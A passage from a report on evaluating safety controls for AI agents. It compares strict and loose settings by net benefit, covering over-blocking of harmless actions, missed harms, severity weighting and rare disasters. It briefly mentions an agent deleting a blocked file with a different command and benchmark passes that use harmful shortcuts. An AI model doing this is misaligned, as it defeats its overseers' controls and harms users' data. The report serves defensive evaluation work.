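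The ranking changes with L. The table gives net benefit per 100,000 actions, so each unit is worth one prevented harm.

| Setting | L = $100 | L = $1,000 | L = $5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | −64.8 | 79.0 | **91.8** |
| Middle | 48.0 | **84.0** | 87.2 |
| Loose | **72.0** | 79.2 | 79.8 |
| No control | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Net benefit measures how much each setting reduces the loss expected without a control, so it always ranks the settings in the same order as expected loss. Its advantage is that it shows prevented harm as a gain and gives a negative score to a control that does more harm than good, such as the strict setting when L is $100.

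A test should count a blocked action as a prevented harm only if the harm doesn't happen anyway. For example, if a control blocks a command to delete a file and the agent deletes the file with another command, the test shouldn't count that block.

People will often disagree about L, but they may not have to settle on a figure. The strict setting beats the middle one whenever L is above about $1,713, so two managers who put the loss at $5,000 and $500,000 would choose the same setting. Their disagreement would matter only if one of them put the loss below that threshold.

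A single average for L also hides differences between harms. Suppose 99 of the 100 harmful actions cost $100 each and the other deletes a customer database, which costs $500,000. If two controls each miss ten actions but only one misses the deletion, that control's misses cost $500,900 and the other's cost $1,000, even though a simple count makes them equally good. The developer should therefore add up the individual costs of the harms each control prevents.

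Li and colleagues found that only two of the 40 benchmarks weight harms by severity. One is ToolEmu, which Plaut used to study safety and helpfulness training. Its safety scale gives a likely mild harm and a possible severe one the same score, 1 out of 3. That is better than counting every harm equally, but a severe harm can be thousands of times as bad as a mild one.

Rare disasters are the hardest case. In the earlier example, one harmful action in 10,000 cost $50 million and the rest cost nothing. A randomized comparison of the strict and middle settings would need about 75 years of traffic under each to show a difference in disasters, so the developer has to estimate the loss from known incidents and expert judgment, then test the control on planted versions of the disaster. Even a control that catches all 300 planted deletions could still miss about 1% of real ones. At $50 million per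 deletion, that would be an expected loss of $500,000 per attempt. The developer therefore has good reason to add a second safeguard, such as a backup that the agent can't reach.

### What to report beside a benchmark change

Li and colleagues propose eight items that every agent safety benchmark should report. They include the over-refusal rate, harm weighted by severity, and how much the results vary between runs. A developer that changes a control also needs comparable figures for the old and new versions. In the worked example, a report on moving from the strict setting to the loose one could look like this, with the same simple benchmark as before:

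| Measure | Strict | Loose |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in benchmark score | 8 points | 0.4 points |
| Harmless actions blocked | 8% | 0.4% |
| Harmful actions missed | 5% | 20% |
| Estimated base rate | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Net benefit per 100,000 actions at L = $5,000 | 91.8 | 79.8 |

The report should explain how the developer found the harmful cases and estimated c and L, and give a plausible range for each error rate. It should also list the most severe harms separately, and give the share of benchmark passes that involved a harmful shortcut and the share of users who switch the control off.

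It should also give the value of L at which the decision would change. Here the loose setting saves $15,185 of work a day and lets through 15 more harmful actions, so it is better than the strict one only if a missed harm costs less than about $1,012.
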